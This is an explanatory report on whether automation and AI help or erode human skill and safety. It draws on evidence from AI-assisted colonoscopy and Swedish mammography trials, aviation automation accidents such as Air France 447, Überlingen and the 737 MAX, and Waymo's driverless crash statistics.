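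In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also urged caution, saying that factors other than AI might have influenced the result. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) classes the finding as a signal that needs testing rather than a demonstrated effect.

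The doctors may have got used to the AI pointing things out, and searched less actively when it was off. Budzyń and colleagues suggest something similar, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when they used AI. It would be surprising if doctors with decades of experience forgot how to recognize an adenoma within three months. Searching less actively would be closer to complacency than to lost skill, and it should wear off once the AI is gone.

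*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, whether or not it was an adenoma. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among less experienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group did significantly worse after they stopped using AI than before they started.

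The Polish and Norwegian results can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. But their trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish drop. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The less experienced doctors were also still learning, which could have hidden a loss.

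Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues that has a similar problem. Doctors' detection without AI did not decline after the AI was introduced, but they may have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence that AI can take over part of a doctor's work without increasing the risk to patients comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this *double reading* or to reading with AI support.

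*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes screening in which an AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists first read the image without the marks. They were told to call back the women with the highest 1% of scores, except for obvious false alarms.

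The AI therefore determined whether a second radiologist read the mammogram. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, and radiologists made the final decision about whether to call a woman back. In the first 80,000 women, using the AI this way reduced the number of readings by 44%, from 83,231 to 46,345.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) counts *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Not all of these were missed at screening, since some tumours grow afterwards. In earlier studies, about 20–30% of interval cancers had already looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram.

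Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, or roughly 82 women against 93. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial does not establish that AI reduced missed cancers. It was designed to test whether AI support was no worse, which the researchers had defined in advance as ruling out an increase of more than 20%. The upper limit of 18% is just inside that margin.

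Screening with AI support caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women correctly got a clear result. The difference in cancers caught may slightly overstate the benefit of AI. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 for double reading, and some of the extra cancers may have been growing too slowly ever to cause harm. Finding such a cancer raises the share of cancers caught without helping the patient. The trial did not measure how many of these cancers there were, or deaths from breast cancer.

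The trial also provides little evidence about deskilling. The same 16 radiologists read mammograms for both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group to read for. They therefore worked without AI in about half their sessions, which may have kept them in practice. But using AI in the other sessions may have made them less careful without it. Budzyń and colleagues raise this concern about colonoscopy trials, where doctors in the comparison group may do worse than doctors who have never used AI. If that happened in Sweden, the trial overstates the benefit of AI.

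### What does lost skill cost?

In the earlier model, the harm from lost skill grew with the share of time people worked without the machine. If the drop measured in Poland is real, doctors there now find adenomas in six fewer of every 100 patients when they work without AI.

To judge whether AI is worth this loss, we have to compare the loss with what AI adds when it is on, and estimates of that gain differ. The table shows how many examinations would have to take place without AI before the loss cancelled out the gain, if AI caused the whole six-point drop.

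| Detection rate with AI on | Change from the original 28.4% | Share of examinations without AI at which loss equals gain |
|---|---|---|
| 36.5%, if the eight-point gain in trials is on top of the doctors' original skill | +8.1 points | 57% |
| 30.5%, if the gain is on top of their reduced skill | +2.1 points | 26% |
| 25.3%, as in the Polish clinics | −3.1 points | None, because detection is lower even with AI always on |

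If the AI is nearly always on, the first two rows support using it. The third doesn't, but its figure may be due to different patients rather than worse doctors. In Norway, less experienced doctors found polyps in almost eight more patients per 100 with AI, while experienced doctors showed no measurable gain. For experienced doctors like these, no measurable benefit would offset any loss of skill.

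A machine can also make mistakes while it is running. Some get through because nobody checks, as in the trials that gave physicians flawed advice, and a doctor who has lost skill will catch fewer of the rest.

The consequences also depend on how long people can wait. Mammograms rarely need to be read within hours, so a hospital whose AI breaks down can delay the work or go back to double reading. In the Swedish trial, mammograms that the AI could not process went through standard reading. Falling back on standard reading only works if there are enough radiologists. A hospital that had cut its staff to match the smaller workload would have 80% more reading to do when the AI was down, and would struggle to keep up even if its radiologists were as skilled as before.

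The crew of Air France 447 lost control of the plane in less than a minute, and nobody else could take over. Such failures are rare, but this one killed 228 people. We have to look at aviation's overall safety record to judge whether autopilots save more lives than are lost in these failures.

### Does practice without the machine help?

The obvious remedy is to make people do the work themselves from time to time. The 1971 experiment gives some support for this, because people who had stopped practising lost their thinking skills within four months, but it doesn't show how much practice is needed, or what kind.

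The simulator test of airline pilots is less encouraging. Seven of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training, and they handled the three failures no better than the others did. Casner and colleagues suspect that this training covers only a few familiar failures, though seven pilots' reports of their own training are thin evidence either way. They still recommend more practice at navigation and diagnosis, either in flight or on computer-based simulators. They also think that hand flying with the flight director on does little to maintain pilots' skill at reading their instruments, because the flight director shows them what to do.

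After Air France 447, the BEA recommended that pilots regularly practice flying by hand near a stall and recovering from one, including at high altitude. It also wanted simulator sessions to include surprises. Pilots who know that the next exercise is a stall don't practice diagnosing one, and the Air France crew got the diagnosis wrong.

If the Polish study's result is real, practice alone may not be enough to preserve skills. After AI arrived, the doctors still did almost half their examinations without it, far more manual practice than most workplaces would allow, yet their detection rate fell. One possible reason is that practice does little for people who have become less vigilant.

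Practising without AI on real patients also means missing some adenomas. If AI finds adenomas in eight more patients per 100, a clinic that switches it off for a tenth of its examinations will miss them in about eight more patients per 1,000. Clinicians can avoid this by practising on simulators, or by looking first and consulting the AI afterwards. The Swedish radiologists looked before consulting the AI's marks, although they could already see the risk score. The trial did not test whether this preserved their skill.

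Tracking unassisted work can also show whether skill is fading, but only with a large sample. A clinic would need about 800 examinations without AI in each of two periods to have a good chance of detecting a six-point drop. A single doctor might take years to do that many, and could lose a good deal of skill before anyone was sure of it.

Designers can also make it easier for a person with rusty skills to take over. The BEA recommended that regulators consider a clear warning when speed readings disagree and an instrument showing the angle of the wings to the air. It also asked for a review of how the stall warning works at very low speeds. These changes would not require pilots to remember more, and would help even a crew that had never practised the failure.

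## What has automation done for the safety of flying?

Pilots have handed safety-critical decisions to machines since before the first passenger jets, and aviation's accident records go back just as far. The jets of the 1950s had simple autopilots. Computers now fly most of an airliner's route, sound an alarm if a mountain is ahead and, in many models, prevent the pilot from raising the nose too far.

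### How much safer flying has become

In 1959, commercial jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, which cites Boeing's records. By 1969 they had fewer than five. In 2025 the rate was between 0.1 and 0.2, depending on which flights are included.

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) covers Western-built jets that carry more than 40 passengers. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, covers scheduled flights by jets and larger propeller aircraft in *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), also includes unscheduled flights.

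| Source | Fatal accidents in 2025 | Flights (millions) | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus | 3 | 35.2 | 0.09 |
| ICAO | 4 | about 38 | 0.11 |
| IATA | 8 | 38.7 | 0.21 |

A single crash can change a whole year's safety figures. In June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 crashed shortly after takeoff, killing 260 people. Airbus leaves the crash out of its figures because investigators have not yet classified the cause. ICAO includes it, and reports that deaths rose from 296 in 2024 to 387 in 2025 even though fatal accidents fell from 10 to 4.

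Accident rates are more reliable over longer periods. IATA puts the rate at one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports that the fatal accident rate for jets fell by 60% between the last two decades.

### Why automation can't take all the credit

Most of the improvement came before airliners had ground-proximity warnings or collision-avoidance systems. By 1969, the fatal accident rate had fallen from 35 per million departures to about 5. Jet engines were becoming more reliable, crews were getting better simulators, and controllers were following more flights on radar. Airbus itself credits regulation, training and safety culture with part of the long decline.

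Similar aircraft also have very different accident rates in different regions. IATA's five-year average for jets is 5.37 accidents per million flights for African airlines and 0.14 for North Asian ones, almost a fortyfold difference. Most of these jets come from the same few manufacturers. African fleets may be older, but differences in maintenance, airports and government oversight probably matter too.

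Airbus groups jets into four generations by their technology. Its figures are averages over ten years.

| Generation | Automation it introduced | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten years ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from 1952 | Early autopilots | 2.45 | around 1981 |
| 2, from 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 | around 2008 |
| 3, from 1980 | Navigation computers, electronic displays, terrain warnings | 0.14 | 2025 |
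| 4, from 1988 | Computers that limit what the pilot's controls can do | 0.04 | 2025 |

The top and bottom rows compare the 1970s with the past decade, so the difference includes the effect of everything else that improved in between. Generations 3 and 4 flew in the same years, so they are easier to compare, but generation 3 aircraft tend to be older and more of them carry cargo. All three fatal accidents that Airbus counts for 2025 involved generation 3 aircraft. An army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington, a 32-year-old cargo jet slid off a runway into a ground vehicle, and an engine came off a 34-year-old cargo jet during takeoff. Newer flight computers would probably not have prevented any of these accidents.

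Newer flight computers limit how far a pilot can raise the nose or bank the aircraft, so they should reduce loss-of-control accidents more than other kinds. Airbus' *Accident Rates by Category & Generation* reports that the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents is 91% lower for generation 4 aircraft than for generation 3, and that generation 4 had none in the last decade. Airbus has an interest in this result, since its aircraft make 79% of generation 4 flights. Still, a large drop in the kind of accident a system targets is better evidence that the system works than a drop in accidents overall.

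### Warnings about the ground

Sometimes a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground, usually in cloud or darkness, without realizing how close it is. Investigators call this *controlled flight into terrain*.

US regulators began requiring ground-proximity warnings on airliners in the mid-1970s. The early systems bounced a radio signal off the ground to measure the aircraft's height, calculated how fast that height was decreasing, and sounded an alarm if a crash was likely. Because the signal pointed downwards, these systems gave little warning of a steep mountainside ahead. In December 1995 an American Airlines jet hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, about 12 seconds after the alarm sounded, killing 159 people.

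Newer systems compare the aircraft's GPS position with a stored map of the world's terrain, and can warn the crew up to about a minute ahead. Airbus reports that the rate of fatal crashes into terrain fell by 87% between generations 2 and 3. It credits terrain warnings, along with electronic displays and navigation computers, which help crews tell where they are. The figures don't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the other equipment.

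These accidents are now rare but still deadly. ICAO counted one in 2025, which accounted for more than a tenth of the year's deaths.

A warning only helps if the pilot acts on it. In May 2012 a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight in Indonesia was heading for a mountain hidden in cloud. The alarm sounded 38 seconds before impact, but the captain thought the terrain map was wrong and switched the system off. All 45 people aboard died. False alarms make pilots more likely to ignore a real warning, and false alarms may be getting more common. GPS spoofing, in which someone transmits fake satellite signals, can give a plane a false position and set off a terrain warning over flat ground. IATA reports that spoofing incidents rose by 193% between 2023 and 2025.

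### Fighter aircraft that pull up by themselves

Fighter pilots may be unable to respond to a warning, because a hard turn can drain blood from the brain and make them pass out. According to *Auto GCAS* by Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, crashing an undamaged aircraft into the ground was the leading cause of death for F-16 pilots.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes over in these situations. Its computer repeatedly calculates the path the jet would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up immediately, and compares that path with a terrain map. The computer does nothing until the jet has almost no room left to recover, then rolls it upright, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override the system, according to Defence Blog.

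The system is designed to act late because fighter pilots dive at the ground on purpose when they attack targets, and would probably switch off a system that kept interrupting them. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighters, lists as one of the design rules that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a crash. In one early case, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the system pulled a jet out of a steep gun attack a split second before impact.

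The US Air Force began fitting the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) to F-16s in 2014. By December 2026 it had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to a Lockheed executive quoted in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), a report on Israel's plan to install it. One of the pilots was a trainee who had lost consciousness (Thuloweit, *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*). The count leaves out a stealth fighter that was upside down over Alaska when the system activated (Popular Science, *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*).

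These cases are better evidence than falling accident rates, because investigators can work out what each aircraft would have done next. An unconscious pilot in a dive would almost certainly have died, but a conscious one might occasionally have pulled up in time, so the true number of lives saved could be slightly lower.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to crashes into terrain and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of them. If both figures are right, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. The 98% estimate comes from the laboratory that developed the system, and 12 saves in 12 years are too few to confirm it.

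Auto GCAS needs no human supervision, so it avoids the problem of people checking it inattentively. It probably also encourages little risk-taking, since few pilots would want to rely on a rescue a second before impact. The US Navy will fit it to two of its jet types, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Automatic emergency braking in cars works on a similar principle.

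### Avoiding other aircraft

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. It sends radio signals to nearby aircraft about once a second, and their *transponders* reply with their altitude. TCAS uses the replies to calculate how soon another aircraft will come dangerously close. It first sounds a "traffic" alert. Then, some 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would meet, it issues an instruction to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend". On most airliners, the pilots then fly the manoeuvre themselves.

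The United States required TCAS on larger airliners by the end of 1993, after a collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people in 1986. Mid-air collisions between airliners were already so rare that comparing rates before and after the requirement reveals little about its effect. Later collisions show the system's limits. In 2006 a business jet hit a Boeing 737 over Brazil, killing 154 people. The business jet's transponder was off, apparently by accident, so neither crew got a warning. In the Washington collision of January 2025, which killed 67, the airliner's crew got a "traffic" alert about 20 seconds before impact, but TCAS does not tell pilots to climb or descend that close to the ground.

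Sudden manoeuvres can also hurt people. Boeing lists two accidents in 2025 in which someone was seriously injured when an airliner responded to a TCAS instruction.

### The Überlingen collision

Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo jet were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Tupolev was carrying 69 people, most of them children on a school trip, and the Boeing was carrying two pilots.

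The controller in Zurich was working alone at two screens while his colleague rested. Technicians had switched off part of the system that would have warned him, and a phone fault prevented controllers in Germany from reaching him. He noticed the danger 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend.

Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's pilots obeyed. The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend, and the controller, who did not know about the TCAS instructions, repeated his order. Both aircraft kept descending until they collided at about 34,900 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

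Germany's accident investigators found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collisions, and TCAS as an additional aid. The Boeing's pilots had learned to follow TCAS.

The aircraft collided because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. TCAS worked as designed, and both crews would have survived if they had both followed it. The controller's order alone might also have prevented the collision. By the time they collided, the Tupolev was about 1,100 feet below its original altitude, so the aircraft would probably have missed each other if the Boeing had stayed level.

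In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets had already narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller instead of TCAS. After Überlingen, international rules made clear that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller says otherwise. A later software version got better at reversing its instructions when one aircraft moves the wrong way.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. In some steep manoeuvres, these engines tended to lift the nose. To make the aircraft handle like older models, Boeing added software called MCAS. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

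On 28 October 2018, technicians in Bali fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with a replacement sensor that read 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew, with an extra pilot in the cockpit, cut the power to the tail's motor and reached Jakarta safely, but their fault report left out much of what had happened.

The next morning, another crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft. Each time MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain used a switch on his control column to bring it back up. MCAS could start again five seconds after he released the switch. He countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea about 11 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people aboard.

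The manual did not mention MCAS. Boeing had asked the FAA for permission to leave it out, and the FAA had agreed. After the crash, Boeing reminded pilots how to cut power to the tail's motor and began work on new software. The FAA calculated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but let the aircraft keep flying.

On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX failed just after takeoff from Addis Ababa, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The crew cut power to the motor that moves the tail, as Boeing had advised, and then had to move the tail with a hand wheel. But the engines were still at takeoff power, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the wheel too hard to turn. The crew apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing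 all 157 people aboard.

By then the 737 MAX had made roughly half a million flights, so its rate was about four fatal accidents per million flights, which is worse than Airbus's figure for the first generation of jets. The two crashes were among 31 fatal accidents in Boeing's accident count for 2016–2025, and they caused 346 of the 1,115 deaths aboard aircraft, almost a third.

The most obvious design error was that MCAS relied on one sensor when the aircraft had two. Boeing had also made MCAS about four times as powerful during development and put no limit on how often it could act. An alert for disagreeing sensors did not work on most of the planes, and Boeing had known this since 2017.

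Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and respond within four seconds. According to a 2020 report by the US House transport committee, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. The real crews also had to deal with a false stall warning and conflicting speed readings, all caused by the same bad sensor.

Pilots' mistakes contributed, and the crew that reached Jakarta showed that the failure was survivable, though they had an extra person to help. Inattention and lost skill, the causes proposed in the erosion argument, don't explain these crashes well. The pilots were trying hard to control the aircraft without the information they needed.

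Regulators grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and switches off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and the pilot can always overcome it by pulling back on the controls.

### Flying with one pilot

Manufacturers want to let one pilot fly a large airliner during the cruise while the other sleeps, so that long flights could carry fewer pilots. A later step would be a single pilot for the whole flight. European rules currently require two pilots on passenger jets.

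The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, commissioned a study of both ideas and concluded that, with today's cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot during cruise is as safe as two. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) gives the detailed findings.

One problem is noticing when the only pilot awake falls ill. In an earlier simulation, a copilot took about 90 seconds on average to notice that the other pilot was impaired, and the monitoring equipment the researchers examined was slower and less accurate, particularly when the impairment was only partial. Another problem is that people can think poorly for up to 35 minutes after waking. In the project's simulator tests, most pilots found it hard to stay out of decisions during a compulsory recovery period.

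A lone pilot also has nobody to catch mistakes. In one test, a pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected it only after the second pilot returned. Toilet breaks are also a problem, because the trial shifts lasted 150 minutes and healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between visits on average.

The study does not prove that flying with one pilot would be more dangerous. Few pilots took part in some of the tests, and manufacturers did not share details of the systems they plan to use. Crews that had just cut short a single-pilot period handled an engine fire as well as other crews, but the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started.

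EASA has postponed its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030, according to Goytia (*EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, 2025). In the meantime, it wants to test new "smart cockpit" technology with two pilots aboard. Ryan reports that the agency is also moving towards specific requirements for AI (*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026). The pilots' union ALPA, which has an interest in protecting pilots' jobs, argues that the pressure for smaller crews has continued under the "smart cockpit" label (*RCO Update the Fight to Keep Two Pilots on the Flight Deck*, 2025).

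The US FAA announced in September 2026 that it would stop letting single pilots fly certain Cessna business jets designed for two pilots. It estimated that these jets had about twice the accident rate of similar jets designed for one pilot, according to National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026). The FAA also found poor training and falsified records. The comparison suggests that flying a two-pilot jet with one pilot is risky, but it doesn't show how much a second pilot would help, because both groups had only one.

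### When a safeguard acts on bad data

Auto GCAS has saved at least 13 pilots, while MCAS caused the deaths of 346 people, even though the two systems have a lot in common. Each moves the controls without the pilot's approval to prevent one specific kind of accident, and a pilot can override either one.

Part of the difference is how often the danger arises. Flying into the ground killed more F-16 pilots than anything else, while airline pilots almost never raise the nose far enough to need MCAS. Suppose a danger arises once in ten million flights, and a sensor falsely reports it once in a million. Then 10 of every 11 activations will be mistakes. A safeguard against a very rare danger needs extremely reliable data.

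The systems also differ in how much harm their mistakes can do. If Auto GCAS activates when it shouldn't, the jet climbs away from the ground. If TCAS gives an unnecessary instruction, a passenger may break a leg. When MCAS activated by mistake after takeoff, it repeatedly pushed a passenger airliner towards the ground.

The repaired MCAS switches off when its sensors disagree, which does little harm because pilots rarely need it. But Air France 447's computers turned off their stall protection when the speed readings failed, just when the crew needed it. A system that replaces a copilot would have the same problem, because if it switched off while the other pilot slept, the pilot at the controls would be alone.

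## Are driverless cars safer than human drivers?

Flying was already fairly safe when computers took over most of the work, but driving is much more dangerous. In the United States, 40,901 people died on the roads in 2023, according to PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), a study by carmakers and the US government. Supporters of driverless cars often say that human error causes 94% of crashes. If so, a machine that never drinks, texts or falls asleep might prevent nearly all of them.

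### Where the 94% comes from

Between 2005 and 2007, NHTSA researchers investigated 5,470 crashes at the scene and normally chose one "critical reason" for each, often the last thing that went wrong. They assigned it to a driver in 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2% and to the road or weather in 2%. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015) gives these figures and warns that a critical reason is not the cause of a crash and does not assign blame. According to Stanford CIS (2013), several NHTSA officials deliberately avoided talking about causes in this context. Yet Vice reported that the agency's website later promoted automated vehicles with the claim that 94% of serious crashes are "due to human error".

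Suppose a driver turns left at a junction where a hedge hides the oncoming traffic, and a speeding car hits her. The researchers might record that she misjudged the gap, but trimming the hedge or installing a speed camera might also have prevented the crash. The researchers inspected vehicles only from the outside, so they would have missed many mechanical faults.

Even if people did cause 94% of crashes, a driverless car would prevent only those in which it did better than the person. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) describes a study that sorted the driver errors in the same survey. Failing to see or notice something accounted for 23% of crashes by itself, and drivers who were drunk, ill or asleep accounted for another 10%. Cars that see better than people and never get tired would prevent about a third of crashes, provided their sensors always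 worked. Decisions such as speeding contributed to about 40% of crashes, which driverless cars would avoid only if their designers made them drive more cautiously than passengers might like.

A machine can also make mistakes that no person would make, and a survey of human drivers can't measure those. The 94% figure also doesn't show how often people drive without crashing. Americans drive an average of about 300,000 miles between police-reported crashes. A machine could avoid every typical human error and still crash more often than that.

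### Automatic braking

Automatic emergency braking is the best-measured form of automation in ordinary cars. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states. Cars with automatic braking ran into the vehicle in front 49% less often than cars without it, and crashes of this kind that caused a moderate or worse injury were 55% less frequent. Newer versions were associated with larger reductions than older ones.

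The version that detects pedestrians and cyclists is much less effective so far. It was associated with 8.5% fewer crashes in which a car hit one of them head-on. The estimate for fatal and serious crashes was similar, but there were too few of these crashes to rule out chance. Systems that only warn drivers who drift out of their lane had no measurable effect on crashes in which a car left the road, while systems that also steer the car back reduced them by about 5%.

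These figures cover cars with the feature, even if the driver had switched it off, so a working system may have a larger effect. But braking can prevent only certain crashes. According to Waymo, about a quarter of crashes involve running into the vehicle in front, so halving those would prevent roughly one crash in eight.

With automatic braking, a person still drives, so nobody has to supervise the system. A driverless taxi has no human driver, which also avoids the problem of inattentive supervision but means that nobody in the car can take over.

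### How Waymo compares its cars with people

Waymo publishes its mileage and its crashes, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate. It counts only miles with no human driver in the car, and takes its crash data from the reports NHTSA requires.

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Because Waymo's cars spend more time in some districts than others, the company weights each district's human crash rate by how much its cars drive there. On this basis, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be a poor benchmark for either city.

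Waymo then corrects for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so about 1.5 happen for every one in police records. Waymo raises human drivers' injury-crash rate accordingly. It does not adjust the rates for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, because drivers are more likely to report those and there is no good estimate of how many go unreported.

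The crash rates for Waymo and human drivers are both measured in vehicles involved in crashes per mile. A crash between two human drivers involves two vehicles whose miles are included in the human benchmark, so counting it only once would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it is.

Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. In June 2026 one of its cars was waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, when a speeding SUV crossed two lanes and hit it, according to the crash report in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. The SUV's driver was seriously hurt, so under Waymo's rules this is an injury crash for Waymo. The human benchmark also includes crashes in which the driver was not at fault.

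### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports its results as percentages and numbers of crashes avoided, which together imply the approximate counts in this table.

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
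|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

These gaps are too large to be due to chance. Waymo had only three serious crashes, but even after allowing for luck, its long-run rate would probably be 85% to 99% below the benchmark. The correction for unreported crashes matters more for the injury figure. Without it, the number of injury crashes expected from police records would be about 696, and Waymo's reduction would be 74%.

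The improvement varies a lot by type of crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Waymo does best at intersections and in crashes that involve no other vehicle. It does least well in rear-end crashes, which make up almost half of its injury crashes. This is to be expected of a careful car among human drivers, because a car stopped at a red light can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

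An 82% reduction is also far more than the one-third reduction IIHS predicted in 2020 for cars that see better than people but take the same risks. Waymo designs its cars to keep to the speed limit, so some of the extra reduction probably comes from more cautious driving.

### What other researchers found

Researchers at Waymo have published this method in peer-reviewed journals. Their study of the first 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes, and a later one covered 56.7 million miles. Peer review makes an obvious error in the method less likely, but the researchers worked for the company they were assessing.

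The main independent check is the IIHS study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which found 68% fewer crashes. The researchers removed minor crashes from Waymo's total instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total. They read Waymo's description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they counted every "maybe" as a yes.

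Those judgments are subjective, but the researchers would have had to misjudge almost half of the crashes they excluded to erase the difference between Waymo and human drivers. They kept 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes and set aside 308 as too minor. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203, so they would have had to wrongly exclude 139 of the 308. They also found 81% fewer crashes with injuries, close to Waymo's own figure.

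Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit another car from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, and that other drivers hit them from behind 40% less often. The second figure is uncertain, because the data are consistent with a rate anywhere from 65% lower to 3% higher. Still, if Waymo's cars often braked too abruptly for the drivers behind them, one would expect them to be hit from behind more often than human drivers are.

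*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crashes that driverless cars have with the mix in a national sample of police reports, which requires no mileage data. Crashes in which one car turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was also much smaller. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle. The comparison can't show how often driverless cars crash, but its results are consistent with Waymo's figures for each type of crash.

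Insurance claims are another source of evidence, and they don't depend on anyone calling the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers from the same postcodes. In 3.8 million miles of driving, Waymo had 76% fewer claims for property damage and none for injuries. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that a follow-up covering 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims. These claims depend partly on who was at fault, so they come closer to measuring how well the car drives.

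### Why deaths are harder to judge

People often want to know whether driverless cars kill fewer people, but deaths are too rare to give a quick answer. Suppose human driving leads to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless car were exactly as dangerous, the chance that it would drive n miles without a death is

e^(−n × 1.09/100,000,000).

If driverless cars had the same death rate as human drivers, the chance of seeing no deaths would fall to 5% after enough miles to expect about 3. A company therefore needs about 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human death rate, to be 95% confident that its cars beat that rate. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a higher US rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles in 2022, at which 224 million miles would be enough.

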